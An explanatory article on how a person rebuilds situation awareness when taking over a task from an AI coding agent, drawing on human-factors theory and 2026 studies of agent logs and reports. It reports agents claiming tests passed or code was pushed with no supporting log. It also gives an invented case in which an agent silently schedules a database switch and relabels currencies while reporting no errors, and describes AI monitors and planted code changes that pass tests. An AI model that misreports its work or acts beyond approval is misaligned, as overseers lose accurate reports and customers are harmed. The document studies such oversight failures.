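# Rebuilding situation awareness from an AI agent's records when taking over its task

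## What a person inherits when an AI agent hands over a task

Situation awareness is what a person knows about the situation they have to act in. The term comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Pilots, drivers and plant operators build situation awareness mostly by watching. A person who takes over a task from an AI agent often did not watch, because the agent worked by itself for minutes or hours, so they must build it afterwards from the records of the work. It is an open question how well people can do this by reading, and how much reading the records leads them to adopt the agent's view of the problem. Both depend on what the records contain and who wrote them.

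### How an agent works, and when a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. The language model in an agent can only return text, so the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the actions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the person types a request, and the model returns text or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool request, which becomes the closing message to the person.

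Anthropic's guide for developers traces a small repair through the cycle. Asked to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, the agent first runs the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the test file. In the third turn it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth it tells the person, in a single sentence, that it has fixed "the auth bug" and the tests pass. Most real sessions are longer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects, and the sessions with any tool use averaged about 65 tool calls.

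A run can also end without that closing sentence. Developers may cap the number of turns or the money an agent spends, sessions crash, and models sometimes decline a request. With a cap of two turns, the agent in Anthropic's example would stop before it edited anything, and whoever took over would find unchanged files and a log with three failures. With a cap of three, the agent would finish the repair and the tests would pass, but it would have no turn left to write it up. The harness attaches a code for why the run stopped, so the successor at least learns that it hit a limit.

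In a takeover, a person assumes responsibility for a task that an AI agent has begun. Many of an agent's stops do not lead to one, because the person answers a question and the agent continues. Anthropic sampled 500,000 turns that Claude Code completed and 500,000 that people interrupted, and used its own model to classify the reasons. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, the person had received enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as manual testing or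 deployment. These two groups come closest to a takeover by choice. The figures do not separate out people who picked up the work after the agent had finished, which is probably more common.

How much a person has missed by then varies widely. The median turn in the same data lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little to catch up on. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People also see less of the work as it happens. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a second program reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones, so the person no longer has to look at each one.

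### The records and who writes them

| Record | What it is | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The tool calls in order, each with its result | The software around the agent |
| Transcript | The whole session: the log together with the agent's plans, reasoning and comments. Many papers call it a trace | Software and agent by turns |
| Diff | A line-by-line list of what changed in files between two points in time | A comparison program, working on the agent's edits |
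| Test results | The output of a program that checks the code, usually one part of the log | The test program. The agent usually picks which tests to run, and when |
| Final report | The agent's closing message on what it did and what resulted | The agent |
| Handoff note | A document that lets a successor, human or machine, continue unfinished work | The agent, sometimes with entries that software fills in |

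The software writes the log as the calls happen, and the agent doesn't choose its wording. The agent's plan and final report come from the same model whose work they describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that this is new for research on trust in automation, which had always assumed that a designer specified the display, log or explanation, and asked whether operators trusted it to the right degree. With agents, much of what the operator reads is the automation's own output.

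An execution log shows which commands ran, in what order, and what they returned, but not why the agent ran them. The log is also less neutral than it seems, because the agent chose every command in it. If the agent never opened a file, the log has no entry for that file, so someone who reads only the log sees just the parts of the problem that the agent examined.

The transcript adds some of the agent's reasons, in its own words, but fewer than one might expect. Only 670 of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus (11.5%) contained any model reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was summarised. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, also describes the reasoning that *Claude Code* shows users as summarised. When a long session nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Claude Code replaces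 the older messages in the model's view with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may disappear. From then on, the agent describes its early work from that summary. Similarly, when subagents (helper agents) take on part of a task, the main agent receives only their closing summaries, so its account of their work is second-hand.

A diff shows the net change to the files, so it omits anything the agent tried and then undid between the two versions compared. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied AI agents that took over interrupted programming tasks from other agents. They observed that a successor with only the project's files cannot tell what the first agent tested, what failed or why a file changed. A diff also omits effects outside the files, so an agent could have altered a live database and left an empty diff. Claude Code's file snapshots, which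 let people undo edits, have the same gap. Anthropic states that they cannot cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments.

Test results are, within limits, the firmest evidence a person inherits, because a program produced them mechanically. But a pass applies only to the code as it stood when the tests ran, so it may not hold if the agent edited the code afterwards. It also does not cover behaviour that no test exercises.

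The final report is the shortest of the records, and the person receives it without asking. By Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's count, it refers to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Nobody wants a list of every file the agent opened, but an omission matters when the missing item would have changed the reader's mind. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent had worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, a password change followed by a visit from another device could cause a server error instead of logging the user out. Its progress reports did not convey this. A language model correctly answered a question about the condition when Xu and colleagues gave it the full record, but not when they gave it only the reports. They chose the case as an illustration, so it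 doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a careful reader of the reports would have had no reason to look for the problem.

Handoff notes are meant to repair some of this. In the structured version that KC and Budathoki tested, software records which source files changed, what the latest change was, and which test command ran last, taking these directly from the logs and saved files. The agent fills in the other fields from the evidence available to it, including what remains uncertain and how risky it would be to undo the work. A reader who knows which fields came from the software and which from the agent can trust them to different degrees. The notes also shortened the successor's opening text, which in their experiment had a median length of 87,000 characters when it included the raw trace and about 10,000 with either kind of note.

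### Situation awareness and what can go wrong with it

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose model of situation awareness is the most widely cited, defined it in 1995 as perceiving the elements in one's surroundings in time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. She treats these as three levels, each building on the one below. For a driver, Level 1 (perception) is noticing that the brake lights ahead have come on. Level 2 (comprehension) is understanding that the gap is closing too fast for the present speed. Level 3 (projection) is expecting the van in the next lane to pull into the space the driver was about to use. Endsley uses "situation awareness" for the state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of reaching it. In her terms, reading an agent's records is assessment, and a person can read many of them and still have poor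 awareness.

AI research also uses "situational awareness" to mean an AI system's own grasp of the context in which it operates, which is a separate subject from the awareness a person needs when taking over a task. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI system's situational awareness alongside its knowledge of itself.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise automation, which becomes apparent when they have to take over. Human-factors researchers attribute it to lapses of vigilance, poorer feedback, and the shift from doing a job to passively watching it. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, argued that when an operator has to take over by hand, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Her point also applies to taking over from an agent that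 has crashed or got stuck repeating itself, but it applies less when a person simply prefers to do the deployment personally.

Anchoring means staying closer to a starting value or first account than the later evidence warrants. In a takeover, the first account is often the agent's final report. Framing is the choice of what the problem is, what counts as relevant and what counts as done. In an example from Anthropic, the request mentioned failing tests in auth.ts, and the agent reported that it had fixed a bug. The agent had therefore decided that the code was wrong and the tests were right. A successor who distrusts the report and reruns the tests will confirm that they pass. That successor has resisted the anchor by checking the claim, but has still accepted the agent's view that the fault was in the code.

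### Seeing the road and reading the record

Research on takeovers developed around cockpits, control rooms and cars, where the person who resumes control can observe the situation directly. According to earlier work that Schwarz describes, a driver may need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to reach full stability, but the driver can see the road as it is now and doesn't have to rely on an account someone else prepared.

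A person who takes over an agent's task still has to check its current state, because every entry in the log can be accurate about the past but out of date. In Claude Code, for example, if a developer switches the project to another branch (a parallel version of its files), the agent works from the new branch's files, but the conversation history stays the same. The transcript then describes files that are no longer the ones on disk.

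Even when nothing else has changed, the state of half-finished work is hard to guess. KC and Budathoki interrupted one model's runs at 181 points across 75 programming tasks. They stopped it after its first edit to the code, its first test result, or its first edit following a failed test, then ran each task's official tests on the files. At 110 points the problem was still unsolved, at 61 the agent had already solved it, and at 10 its edits had broken something that used to work. These proportions are specific to that model and those stopping points. But the successor has a different job in each case (finish the work, leave it alone, or repair the damage), and the files are not labeled to show which one applies. KC and Budathoki therefore presented every trace and note as historical evidence and told successors to inspect the project before relying on these records. Their successors were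 AI agents, but the instruction suits human readers too.

A person with time to spare can search the agent's log for the moment a test first failed and work forward from there, whereas a driver cannot replay the last ten minutes of road. The effort needed to check the current state depends on the task. For auth.ts, the person runs the tests again. After a deployment or a change to a live database, they have to query the running system, because the diff and file snapshots don't cover it.

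## Theory: the three levels of situation awareness applied to reading a record

An invented case shows what a person working only from records must do at each of Endsley's levels. A company wants to move its billing service, the program that issues and tracks customer invoices, from an old database to a new one. On Wednesday at 9 a.m. an engineer gives the job to an AI agent. The agent creates empty tables in the new database, changes the service to write every new invoice to both databases, and starts copying the old invoices across. The remaining steps are to compare the two copies, switch the service to reading from the new database, and retire the old one.

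At 4 p.m. on Friday the agent reaches its spending cap and stops without a final report. In its last progress message, it wrote that new invoices were reaching both databases, that the copy was 53% complete (212 of 400 batches) with no errors, and that the comparison and the switch were still to do. The first engineer has left for the weekend, and a colleague takes over.

### Level 1: what changed and what is running

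The successor first needs to know which files the agent changed, which data it changed, and what is running now. The diff shows the file changes, which include the new table definitions and the code that writes each invoice twice, but it doesn't show changes to the invoices themselves. The execution log contains the copying commands and the result of each batch, so the successor can work out how far the copy had got by 4 p.m. Neither record shows whether the copy is still running. The agent started it as a background process on a server, and such a process can continue after the agent stops or end when the agent does, so the successor has to query the server.

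The easiest mistake at this level is to read an old log entry as a current fact. A successor can also miss an action because it changed something in an unexpected place. At 9:40 on Wednesday, the agent added an entry to the server's job scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. That entry will switch the service to the new database at 2 a.m. on Sunday, when few customers are online. The command is one line in a log of several hundred, and the diff omits it because the scheduler's settings are not among the project's files. The last progress message lists the switch as a remaining step, so a reader would assume that someone still has to do it.

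### Level 2: why, and whether it was the right problem

Comprehension starts with the reasons for what the successor has found. The copy runs in small batches with a pause after each because the agent first tried to copy everything in one operation, at 10:15 on Wednesday, which locked the invoice table and stalled the live service for four minutes. The agent cancelled that operation and wrote the batch version. The transcript records both attempts, but the diff contains only the second. A successor who reads only the diff might think the batches are needlessly slow, change the code to a single copy, and stall the service again.

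It is harder to tell whether the agent solved the right problem. Early in the copying, the new database rejected 1,140 invoices because their currency field was blank. The agent filled the blanks with US dollars, reran the batch, and described this in the transcript as fixing a formatting error. In the old service, however, a blank meant the currency of the customer's own country, so a bill for 200 Canadian dollars became a bill for 200 US dollars. That rule is in a part of the old code that the agent never opened, so it appears nowhere in the log or the transcript. The agent treated the job as copying every row, but the company wanted each customer to owe the same amount after the move as before. A successor who counts the rows in the copied batches won't find the error, because the counts match exactly.

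The successor can catch this only with knowledge from outside the records. Someone who knows the business might stop at the words "US dollars" in the transcript, while someone who doesn't will see an error followed by a sensible repair.

### Level 3: what runs or breaks next

The successor has to calculate what will happen next from the log. The batch copy began at 11 a.m. on Wednesday and completed 212 batches in 53 hours, or four an hour. The remaining 188 will take another 47 hours, so the copy will end at about 3 p.m. on Sunday. The switch will happen 13 hours earlier. If nobody intervenes, the service will then start reading from a database that lacks 52 batches, or 13% of the old invoices, and the customers on those invoices will appear to owe nothing.

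The agent scheduled the switch when it still planned a single copy, which it expected to take three hours. It later changed the method but not the schedule. The plan in the transcript contains a forecast that was reasonable on Wednesday morning but out of date by lunchtime, and a successor who adopts the plan adopts that forecast too. The successor could also know every fact involved and still miss the problem, because nothing in the records prompts the reader to compare the speed of the copy with the date of the switch.

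In Endsley's model, people need not go through the levels in order. They alternate between noticing what stands out and searching for what their goals require. A successor who begins by asking what will happen to billing before Monday has a reason to look for scheduled jobs, and will probably find the Sunday entry sooner than one who reads the log from the top.

### Measuring awareness by freezing the task

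In 1988 Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness separately from performance. A pilot flies a simulated mission. At moments the pilot cannot predict, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks about the current situation, for instance where the other aircraft are and what the nearest one is about to do. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's data. The questions come from interviews with experienced operators about the goals of the job, the decisions it involves and the information each decision needs.

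For the billing case, a researcher could build a working copy of the company's systems in the state the agent left them, give the successor the records, and interrupt the reading after half an hour to ask questions. At 4:30 p.m. on Friday, the questions might look like this.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Answer from the last progress message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the copy still running, and how many batches has it completed? | Yes, 214 | Unknown, 212 |
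| 1 | Which scheduled jobs will affect the billing service this weekend? | The switch at 2 a.m. on Sunday | None |
| 2 | Why does the copy run in small batches? | A single copy stalled the live service | Unknown |
| 2 | Are the amounts in the copied invoices correct? | No, some have the wrong currency | Yes, the copy had no errors |
| 3 | When will the copy finish at its present speed? | About 3 p.m. on Sunday | Unknown |
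| 3 | Which database will the service read from at 3 a.m. on Sunday? | The new one, with 48 batches still missing | The old one |

The method needs some changes to work with readers. The correct answers have to come from the running system, since the records may be out of date. The questions can also show readers what to look for. A reader who has just been asked about scheduled jobs will go and look for one, so each person can be tested with only one freeze.

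SAGAT blanks the displays before asking questions, which raised the worry that it mainly tests memory. Endsley answered this by reporting that pilots could answer accurately for five or six minutes after a freeze. But a person taking over a database move can keep the log open all weekend, so it matters little whether they remember the batch count. Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays visible and measures awareness by how quickly people answer correctly. For a takeover with hours to spare, that is closer to the skill needed, which includes knowing where to look.

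Neither method helps much with framing, because whoever writes the questions has already decided what matters in the situation. If the researcher also thought of the job as moving every row, they would not ask about currency, and a successor could answer every question correctly and still send out wrong bills.

### Why a ready-made frame is hard to give up

SAGAT measures what a person knows at a given moment. Researchers use theories of sensemaking to explain how the person came to know it and why they might hold on to a mistaken understanding. Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman use "sensemaking" to mean the process of building that knowledge, including the strategies people use and the obstacles they meet.

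Klein, Moon and Hoffman set out the data/frame theory in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006). A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis, that accounts for the data and guides the search for more (*Data-Frame Theory*, Gary Klein's website). In their account, a frame shapes what counts as data, and data can force a person to change the frame.

*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), lists six things people do with frames. They seek one when they have none, elaborate it with new detail, question it when something doesn't fit, preserve it by explaining the misfit away, compare it with competing frames, or replace it (reframing).

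The successor in the billing case doesn't have to seek a frame, because the progress message supplies one in which the move is healthy and half done. If the successor then adds up the invoices by currency and finds fewer Canadian-dollar invoices in the new database than in the old, the frame already explains this, since the copy is incomplete and some invoices have yet to arrive. So the successor preserves the frame and moves on. Contrary evidence is unusually easy to explain away when work is half finished, because almost any discrepancy can pass for something the agent had not got to yet. The successor could test this explanation by comparing only the batches that the agent had already copied, where any missing Canadian-dollar invoice must have another cause. But a person has to doubt the frame a little before that check seems worth running.

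Preserving a frame is often right. Most of the differences between the two databases on Friday afternoon come from the unfinished copy, and a successor who reconsidered the frame at each one would never finish. The theory describes both preserving a frame and abandoning it, but doesn't predict which a given reader will do or how strongly a first account will influence them. Experiments on anchoring measure that influence directly.

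In the Army research that produced the model, people did read about events they hadn't watched. In the first year, the researchers gave 12 specialists in information operations, six experts and six novices, scenarios based on incidents from peacekeeping in Bosnia. Each scenario consisted of 11 to 17 situation reports, which participants read one at a time and commented on. In one scenario, an unresolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which people leaving the camp carried to another. The researchers also included messages unrelated to the main story. Both experts and novices looked for connections between messages, including the unrelated ones.

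Over the three-year project, Sieck and colleagues found that experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that didn't fit, and that they tried to understand the situation before working out what to do. They also concluded that even experts rarely have a complete mental model of a complex situation and instead rely on fragments, such as local links between cause and effect and rules of thumb. These were small studies of one profession, and participants in the Bosnian scenarios had to build their own story from raw reports. Someone who starts from an agent's summary has a finished story before seeing any evidence, so the studies may understate how hard it is to question that story.

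### From single outputs to whole trajectories

Most earlier research on how people work with AI looked at a person accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a person working with an agent has to be aware of its whole trajectory, the sequence of steps it chooses and revises as it works. They keep Endsley's three levels and restate what each covers.

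At Level 1, the person has to recognise the points where the work changed course and the early steps that limit what can happen later. In the billing case, these are the scheduler entry at 9:40 on Wednesday and the move from a single copy to batches later that morning. At Level 2, the person checks that each output is correct and also judges whether the way the agent has broken down the problem still fits the goals. Lou and colleagues warn that a misunderstanding at this stage may not show up as an error straight away, but can establish a flawed picture that distorts later expectations. The currency repair fits that description because the next person to notice it could be a customer in Toronto.

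For Level 3 they introduce the term "projection congruence", the degree to which person and AI expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. People and agents can agree on the current state and the aim and still differ about what the agent may do next. The first engineer may have assumed that the agent would ask before switching the service over, while the agent had treated the switch as part of the job. If the successor restarts the agent to finish the copy, the same mismatch will recur. Updates to the model, its instructions or its tools can also change how the agent behaves from one session to the next, which Lou and colleagues call "regime uncertainty". Wednesday's transcript is therefore an imperfect guide to what the agent will do on Saturday.

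They also want agents to keep structured records of the inputs they took into account, the intent they inferred and the future states they considered. Such an entry might have read "switch on Sunday at 2 a.m., assuming the copy is complete", and a successor could have checked the assumption in a minute. They concede that translating a model's internal states into something people can interpret is still difficult.

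The paper is a commentary with a research agenda and no experiment. Its more striking claims, such as the claim that repeated updating between person and agent can widen a misunderstanding, still need testing. The restatement is less new than it may sound, since Endsley's 1995 definition already covered change over time. The paper is most useful to a reader of records at Level 2, where it changes the question from "is this output right?" to "is this a sensible way to divide up the problem?"

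### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

How much a person learns from a record also depends on the abilities they bring to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument builds on Bainbridge's point that an operator who has to step in needs more skill than usual. Agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can review them, and they ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose some of the skill needed to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if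 it passed its tests. Relying on the plan in this way would be a serious mistake in the billing case, because the plan and the scheduler conflict on whether someone still needs to start the switch.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to skim and harder to question. Successors would then inherit records that agents had learned to write for inattentive readers.

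They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the user's judgment, and that no interface cures fatigue. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

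The reply on adaptation is weaker than the other two. It shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but leaves open whether people can learn to do it. Also, only some of the paper's evidence concerns people who supervise agents. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays with a language model. Skill may decline in both groups, but the size of the effect on supervisors is uncertain.

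Two of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose apply directly to takeovers. A user can record their own view before seeing the agent's. Before opening the progress message, the billing successor might write down the conditions for switching databases safely. "Every old invoice has arrived with the right amount" would be near the top of most lists, and it would give the successor their own frame to compare with the agent's. A user can also check summaries of an agent's work against the raw log. In the billing case, the successor would then see the 1,140 rejected invoices alongside the claim of "no errors". Mitchell and colleagues do not test either remedy on people taking over from agents.

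### Is situation awareness a sound concept?

Researchers have disputed the concept of situation awareness since the 1990s, and their objections affect what we can conclude from a takeover's success or failure. John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations based on it can be circular. An investigator infers from an operator's wrong response that they had lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the response. If customers receive wrong bills on Monday, a review could blame the successor's "poor situation awareness" and explain nothing. To explain the error, it would have to name the fact the successor lacked, such as the Sunday entry in the scheduler, and have evidence of what the successor knew other than the bad outcome.

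In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further and called situation awareness a folk model, a familiar label that replaces an explanation without breaking the problem into parts that researchers can measure. They argued that such labels spread easily to new cases and are hard to prove wrong. Dekker has also criticised the role of hindsight, because an investigator who knows the outcome compares the operator's picture with the facts that turned out to matter. After Sunday, the scheduler command looks like an obvious warning, but on Friday afternoon it was one line among several hundred, most of them harmless.

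Endsley's main reply is that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, using methods such as SAGAT, and that either can be good while the other is poor. A successor who knows about the Sunday switch may still delete the wrong scheduler entry, and one who suspends all scheduled jobs every Friday out of habit avoids the damage without knowing about the switch. Because awareness is measured separately, a claim that a successor had it can turn out to be false, which answers the objection in principle.

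Endsley's 2019 meta-analysis found strong links between measured awareness and performance. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues replied that she had included only positive, statistically significant results, which made a positive finding inevitable. When they removed that filter, the average effect was smaller. A good score on questions like those in the table above is therefore a reason to expect a better takeover, but a weaker reason than the 2019 figures suggest.

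Neville Stanton and colleagues have a different objection. In their 2006 theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and artefacts, and no single member needs all of it as long as information reaches whoever needs it at the right time. The theory fits the billing case well, because the date of the switch is in the scheduler, the meaning of a blank currency field is in the old code, and the purpose of the move is in the first engineer's head. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* takes the data/frame model in a similar direction by treating sensemaking as spread across people and the representations they work with.

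Endsley replies that artefacts hold information but are not aware of anything. The scheduler contains the time of the switch, and it will start the switch at 2 a.m. whether or not the invoices have arrived. Endsley's position seems stronger for a takeover, because one person now has to decide whether to stop the job, and the scheduled time helps only if that person knows it. Stanton's account is more useful for deciding what the records should contain. While the agent was working, it connected the scheduler, the copy and the plan, however imperfectly, and that connection was lost when it stopped. The successor can still find each piece, but has to know that the pieces belong together.

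## Measurements of the records agents leave behind

Researchers can measure a good deal about an agent's records without human readers. They can compare the final report with the log of the same session, or give the records to another AI system and see how far it gets with the task. Both methods show what information the records contain, but measuring how people perform with them requires experiments with people.

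### Scoring a report against a log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions, and about 83% came from Claude Code. They could not compare a sentence in a plan or report directly with a command in the log, so they sorted the contents of all three into six types of action: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the steps from the plans and the claims from the reports.

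This turned each session into as many as three sequences of action types: P for the plan, L for the log and R for the report. LCS stands for the longest common subsequence, the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. The three measures are:

Omission = 1 − (log entries that at least one claim matches) ÷ (all log entries)

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ (steps in P)

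Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ (steps in R) − LCS(R, L) ÷ (steps in R)

A variant of the auth.ts repair shows how they work. Suppose the agent plans to read the file, edit it and run the tests. It reads auth.ts, reads the test file, edits auth.ts, reads auth.ts again to check the edit, and stops. It then reports that it fixed the bug and that the tests pass. The plan is read, write, execute; the log is read, read, write, read; and the report is write, execute.

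The report's claim about the fix matches the edit in the log, but its claim about the tests matches nothing there, so omission is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1/3. Both steps in the report fit the plan but only one fits the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to what the agent intended than to what it did.

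In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, which gives the figure of one action in eleven. Divergence averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions that had both a log and a recoverable plan, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. These figures probably understate how far agents strayed from their plans, because the method compares types of action and ignores their targets, so a plan to edit the login page matches a log in which the agent edited the payment page. The median log was also about ten times as long as the median plan (59 actions against six steps), so the method could match most planned steps to some logged action.

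Developers were as likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had departed from its plan as when it had followed the plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). A departure from the plan alone gives a successor no reason to expect bad code.

Which plan the successor reads also matters. In 535 sessions, the agent left both a structured task list and plans in prose, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 where 1 is perfect agreement. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plans later, after reading some of the code. A successor who reads only the task list is likely to get the agent's ideas from before it understood the problem.

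### Which omissions matter

The omission score of 0.906 is high mostly because the reports are short and the method lets each claim match at most one action. The median report contained four claims. If each matched a different action in a log of 59, the omission score would still be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. With the average of about 65 calls per session, it would be 0.94. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a median of 0.949, so the typical report scored almost as well as a report of its length could. A sentence such as "I updated all the payment handlers" might describe twelve edits, but the method would credit it with one.

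The estimate that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log has a similar limit. The researchers gave a language model only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken. They scored the list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a list for being correct and for covering the whole log. The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A list of four correct actions would score only 0.127 against a log of 59. Even a high score would mean little for a takeover, because the model named only types of action, not files or commands. Its list might show that the agent made three edits, but not where.

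They also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer would make those guesses, for instance that the agent read a file before editing it, and so would probably recover more of the routine steps than the model did. The surprising steps would be just as hard for a developer to guess.

The omission score counts every action equally, which is its main weakness as a guide for successors. In the billing case, the successor needed only the scheduler entry that would switch the databases on Sunday. A four-claim report that mentioned this entry would get the same score as one that mentioned four file reads.

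A more useful measure would focus on the actions with the worst consequences. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 actions (0.3% of the total) that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes or forced pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history. They give no separate omission rate for these commands. They did find that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is statistically clear but too small to serve as a warning. Later changes are also only a rough sign of a bad report, since developers rewrite some good code and miss some bad code.

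### Drift toward the plan

Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair score across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. But the predicted score was 0.77 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the agent followed none of its plan than when it followed all of it. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this difference. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back toward those plans.

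Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order. Any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so the repair score cannot be above zero. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, so some upward slope would appear even if agents didn't tend to write their plans back into their reports. Adjusting for length doesn't remove this effect. Pairing each report with the plan from an unrelated session would show how much of the slope this effect explains, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

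The share of reports that lean toward the plan also depends on the formula. A version of the repair score that divides by the combined length of the two sequences was positive in 73.1% of sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich prefer the version above because the alternative penalises any comparison with a long log. They also say that the drift is in the order and type of actions reported, and does not show that agents misreport outcomes or intend to mislead.

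Drift toward the plan is therefore plausible but not well measured. The successor still has reason to check any planned step that the report lists as done, especially where the log shows that the agent changed course. In the auth.ts variant, that step would be running the tests.

### The check on accuracy that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often an agent's claims are false, which is what a person taking over would most like to know. When a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. Rules like this settled about 45% of the claims. For most of the others, a language model read the logged actions that might support the claim and decided whether they did.

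They then judged 99 of the claims by hand, without first seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with them on 56% of these claims. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.185. The model was more lenient, accepting 67% of the claims while they accepted 36%. It accepted 37 claims that they rejected and rejected seven that they accepted.

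Across the full set of verdicts, 35.3% of claims were labeled unsupported. Because the check failed, they conclude only that the true share is probably higher. The hand-coded sample can't replace this figure because it doesn't represent reports in general. It contained only claims that the simple rules couldn't settle, and they had balanced it across the model's verdicts.

In individual cases, agents made claims that their logs did not support. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands in its log that touched the tests were text searches, so it had never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only displays the current status. A third reported that it had created a request to merge its code, but its log contained no command to do so. An unsupported claim may still be true, since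 the tests might well pass if someone ran them. But a successor can check claims like these in a minute by searching the log for the command the agent would have had to run.

A successor who doesn't want to read the log might ask a language model whether the log supports the report. The failed check suggests this is unreliable, because the model in this study would often have answered yes when a careful reader answered no. The study used only one model as the judge, and it came from the same family as most of the agents it was judging, so the result may not hold for other models.

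### Choices the user never sees

Another way to study important omissions is to start with choices that mattered and test whether anyone can find them in the records. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such a test, AgentMonBench, which has three parts with 100 examples each. It measures how well AI monitors, models that review another agent's work, can identify choices that the user should have had a chance to approve.

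For SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 conditions from detailed written requirements for whole software projects, so the code followed rules that the requirements no longer mentioned. One deleted condition specified how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, and that choice could reverse the models' ranking. The monitor has to find such rules in the code and recognise that somebody chose them.

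SilentSwap instead keeps the requirements complete but adds five changes to each project's code that contradict them, and the project's existing tests still pass. In one example, an answer should count as correct only if it matches exactly, but the altered code accepts any answer with a similar meaning. Sun and colleagues made all 500 changes deliberately, so they aren't evidence of how often agents make such changes. But they do show that a successor can rerun every test, see them all pass, and still inherit software that violates its requirements.

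FeedbackTrace comes from real sessions in SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. Sun and colleagues chose sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, and cut each record just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the choice that needed the user's approval. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

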